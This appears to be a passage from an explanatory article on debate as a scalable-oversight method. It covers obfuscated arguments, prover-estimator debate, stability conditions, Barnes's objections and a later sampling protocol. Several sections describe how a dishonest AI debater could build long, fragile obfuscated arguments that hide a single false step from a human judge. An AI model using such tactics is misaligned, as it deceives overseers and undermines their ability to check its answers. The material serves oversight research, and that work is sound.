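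Barnes and Christiano recommend that debaters state each probability on the assumption that the earlier claims are true. In this example, the first claim gets 99/100, the second 98/99, the third 97/98, and so on until the last, which gets 0. The product is therefore 0, which is correct.

This lets the honest debater express the objection without proving it. One debater tells the judge that there is a mistake somewhere, and the other says there isn't. She can check some of the claims herself, but each one she finds to be true only slightly raises her credence that they all are. If she starts at even odds that all hundred claims are true and finds no mistake in ten of them, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.9, which raises her credence to 0.53. She would have to check 89 of the hundred to reach 0.9.

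Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would succeed in a real debate, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard. They were more worried about their physics questions, where they could construct obfuscated arguments that looked like honest ones for every question they had been studying. To construct such an argument, a debater defends a false claim F with two others, A and "if A, then F", where A is about 50% likely to be true. Exactly one of the two is false. The debater can support each of them in the same way, which gives four claims, then eight, still with only one false. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, each with a probability of about 0.992 of being true.

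Honest arguments in these experiments could be just as long and fragile. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater at the end of a branch, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate so that the honest side doesn't have to find the mistake. The two debaters have different jobs. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question and defends her answer by splitting it into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only gives probabilities. In the version of July 2026, a debate runs as follows:

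1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the correct answer is "yes".
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, about right or too high.
3. Alice splits the claim into q subclaims. An agreed rule, such as "true if most of the subclaims are true", determines the claim's truth from theirs.
4. Bob gives a probability to every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
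5. The referee, a simple program, draws one combination at random using Bob's probabilities and applies the rule. The outcome is 1 for true or 0 for false.
6. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debate repeats from step 2 with that subclaim and the probability Bob gave it.
7. After d rounds of splitting, the human judge decides whether the last subclaim is true.

The rounds count down from k = d to k = 0. In each round, Alice receives

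rᵏ × s × (outcome − p),

where p is Bob's probability for the current claim, and s is 1 if she said it was too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. In the last round, the judge's answer serves as the outcome. Alice also receives rᵈ⁺¹ at the start if a random draw from Bob's first probability agrees with her answer. Bob receives the negative of her total. Since r is usually less than 1, later rounds count for more.

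Suppose five trials of a drug all found a benefit, and the question is whether a majority did. Alice correctly says "yes". The debate has one round of splitting, with one subclaim for each trial, and r is 1/2. The table gives Alice's average reward for three ways Bob could play.

| Bob's probabilities | At the start | When the referee compares his probabilities | When the judge checks a trial | Total |
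|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the majority, 1 for each trial | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 for the majority, 1 for each trial | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 for the majority, 0.52 for each trial | 0.05 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

In the second row, Bob's probabilities contradict each other, and Alice profits because she said the first was too low. In the third row, he makes them consistent. To give the majority claim an 80% chance of failing, he has to treat three of the five trials as negative 80% of the time, so he must give each trial at least a 0.8 × 3/5 = 0.48 probability of being negative. Alice then picks any trial, and the judge confirms that it found a benefit, so Bob does best by telling the truth.

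Now suppose Alice is dishonest and uses the argument about the hundred intervals. For simplicity, assume the judge can check any single interval. Bob starts with a probability of 0 that the number is prime. He then spreads his probability equally over the hundred combinations with exactly one false claim, so each claim has a probability of 0.99. This is consistent with his first answer, and Alice gains nothing so far. If she picks an interval and says that 0.99 is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99% of cases and loses 0.99 in the remaining 1%, for an average of 0. Saying that it is too high also averages 0, so Bob defeats the argument without knowing where the mistake is.

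Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two general results. The first, completeness, concerns an honest Alice who knows the answers to all the subclaims and has an argument that isn't too fragile. Write ρ for the most fragile argument the protocol allows, measured as explained below, and set r to 1/ρ. However Bob plays, her average payoff is then at least

1/ρᵈ⁺¹.

The second result, soundness, concerns any Alice, honest or not. For every strategy she might use, Bob has a reply that keeps her average payoff over many questions to at most

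(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is a small number. If Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds as well as he can, she therefore does best by answering nearly all questions correctly, provided that she can usually find arguments that meet the conditions of the first result.

Bob may need more computation than Alice, by a factor that grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims Alice makes per split. Going from five subclaims to ten multiplies his work by about 65,000, so the result is useful only when Alice makes a few subclaims at a time. The proof shows that Bob has a good strategy, but it relies on a construction that needs the correct answers and that nobody could run, so training would have to find the strategy another way.

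### Stable and fragile arguments

An argument is ρ-stable if small doubts about its subclaims lead to at most ρ times as much doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, if someone gets each subclaim wrong with a probability of at most ε, the rule must give the wrong result with a probability of at most ρ × ε, however the errors are related to one another. (An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error because of how it defined stability. Three of the paper's authors found this and corrected it.)

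Suppose 60 out of 90 studies find a drug effective, and the claim is that a majority do. The claim fails only if at least 15 of the 60 are wrong. Someone who rejects 15 of the 60 at random makes the claim fail every time, and gets each of the 60 wrong with probability 15/60 = 1/4. The argument is therefore stable with ρ = 4.

A proof with a hundred steps is much more fragile. Rejecting one step at random always makes the proof fail, although each step has only a 1/100 chance of being rejected, so ρ is 100. If an honest Alice presents such a proof while r is still 1/2, Bob can say that the conclusion has probability 0 and each step has probability 0.99. She then gains 0.01 when the judge confirms a step. That is far less than the 0.25 she would gain with a stable argument, and almost the same as the dishonest Alice gains with the hundred intervals. The developer could allow for fragile arguments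 by setting ρ to 100, but the guaranteed payoff for honesty would then fall to 1/10,000, a difference so small that it is hard to learn from.

Stability also affects which probability claims the debaters can settle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't discuss such claims, but their definition of stability applies to the twenty clues that together support a probability of 0.94, or odds of 16 to 1. If each subclaim is that one clue is genuine, and the rule multiplies the likelihood ratios of the genuine clues, then each favourable clue that turns out to be false halves the odds.

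| Claim about the probability | Favourable clues that must be false to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.7 | 3 | 4 |
| At least 0.85 | 2 | 6 |
| At least 0.9 | 1 | 12 |

All three claims are true, but the evidence supports the lowest threshold most robustly. Alice can defend "at least 0.7" as easily as she can defend the two-thirds majority of studies. The claim needed by the doctor who requires 90%, "at least 0.9", is the most fragile of the three because a single false clue would defeat it.

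In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) say that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth. If three independent experiments each have a 90% chance of being right, a majority of them is right 97% of the time, so the conclusion is more certain than any single experiment. If all three use the same instrument and are wrong only when it is faulty, the figure is still 90%. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a human judge could tell these cases apart, and how often real questions have independent evidence.

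### Barnes's objections

Beth Barnes, who had written with Christiano about obfuscated arguments, was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think people should change their minds much about whether obfuscation is a problem. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, she called the claim in the paper's title to avoid obfuscation a bit misleading. She had always seen the problem as one of distinguishing honest arguments from obfuscated ones. A judge can easily avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but will then also reject honest arguments that look similar. Barnes said the protocol doesn't solve the examples in her original post.

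She also thought that the stability condition excluded too much, including any proof in which every step has to be right. She was commenting on the 2025 version, but the hundred-step proof shows that her objection still applies under the corrected definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept the limitation, writing that their protocol can't distinguish true from false arguments when they are unstable, so it rejects both. They suggest that debaters might give computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use probabilities for the rest.

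Irving agreed with Barnes's first comment, and added that most experiments since the original debate paper had been too weak to detect obfuscation. Jacob Pfau questioned Barnes's conclusion. He thought that many people who knew about obfuscated arguments should be reassured to learn that they only prevent honest debaters from winning and don't let dishonest ones win. This is reassuring for anyone who had feared that dishonest debaters would win, but it changes little for someone who needs a verdict on a question whose only known argument is fragile.

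Barnes thought the remaining problem might be manageable if obfuscated arguments were rare in practice, or if honest debaters could usually find a short, stable argument for what they know. She thought it plausible that the honest debaters in her experiments had used the wrong tactics and should have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Alternatively, a better protocol might detect whether the debaters would be able to find a mistake if there were one. They would be able to find any mistake in the proof that a primality test works, because they understand the mathematics behind it, but they would not be able to find one in the hundred intervals.

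### What Bob's probabilities mean

In prover-estimator debate, the agreed rules and the human judge's answers determine whether the correct answer to each subclaim is 0 or 1. Bob gives an interval a probability of 0.99 only because he can't factor the number. With unlimited computing power, he would know which interval contains the factor, and would give that interval 0 and the others 1. His probabilities therefore express uncertainty due to limited computation.

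To express how strongly the evidence supports a drug, the debaters have to put the drug's chance of working in the claim itself, as in "the probability that the drug works is at least 0.7". Bob's number is then his credence that this statement is true.

Bob also chooses his probabilities to win a game. They need to be accurate enough that Alice can't profit by calling them too high or too low, but not as accurate as possible. In the proof of soundness, he uses probabilities that she can't distinguish from the truth on average. This resembles calibration, but only against Alice, because an opponent who could factor large numbers would quickly find the interval where 0.99 is far too high. When a commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, Irving replied that the theory assumes they have the same knowledge, as two copies of one model would.

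If the protocol works as intended, little uncertainty remains in the main answer. When Alice knows the truth and can defend it with a stable argument, Bob does best by giving her answer a probability of 1. A first estimate of 0.7 from a well-trained Bob would suggest that Alice's answers to such questions are unreliable.

Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, pointed out that people might be consistently biased, for example by rating pleasant claims as more probable. Bob can't correct this, because the judge's answers count as the truth in the last round. Irving called this a big issue and said it needed more research.

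### Sampling instead of estimating

Li and colleagues' 2026 protocol keeps the stability condition but no longer requires Bob to give probabilities. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob calculates ρ, the sensitivity of her argument, and she loses at once if it is above the limit. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, favoring those that matter most to the conclusion, and the debate continues with that one. After d rounds the judge decides whether Alice was right about the last subclaim, and the verdict is only that she wins or loses.

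Bob needs to understand how the argument fits together, but he never has to judge whether a subclaim is true. If Alice is wrong about the main claim, he catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. In a debate about the two-thirds majority, with ρ = 4 and one round, this bound is 1/4. If Alice is right and has a stable argument, she always wins.

These guarantees are stronger than those of prover-estimator debate. They hold for each question, whereas the earlier soundness result held on average over many questions. Bob also has one strategy that works against every Alice, which Li and colleagues expect to make training more stable.

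The new protocol accepts no more arguments than the old one. The hundred-step proof still loses unless the developer allows ρ = 100, and then Bob catches a single mistake only once in a hundred debates. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. Any such protocol needs a number of answers roughly proportional to ρᵈ. The better protocol Barnes hopes for would therefore have to relax that assumption, and Li and colleagues don't know how to do this.

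Although the verdict has no degrees, repeated verdicts can support a credence. Suppose ρ is 4, there is one round, the judge makes no mistakes, and Alice always has a stable argument when she is right. A false claim survives one debate with probability at most 0.75, and ten with probability at most 0.75¹⁰, or about 0.056. A true claim survives all ten, so ten wins in a row have a likelihood ratio of at least 1/0.056, or about 18, and raise a reader from even odds to a credence of at least about 0.95. With three rounds instead of one, a false claim might survive each debate with probability 63/64, and ten wins would guarantee a credence of only 0.54.
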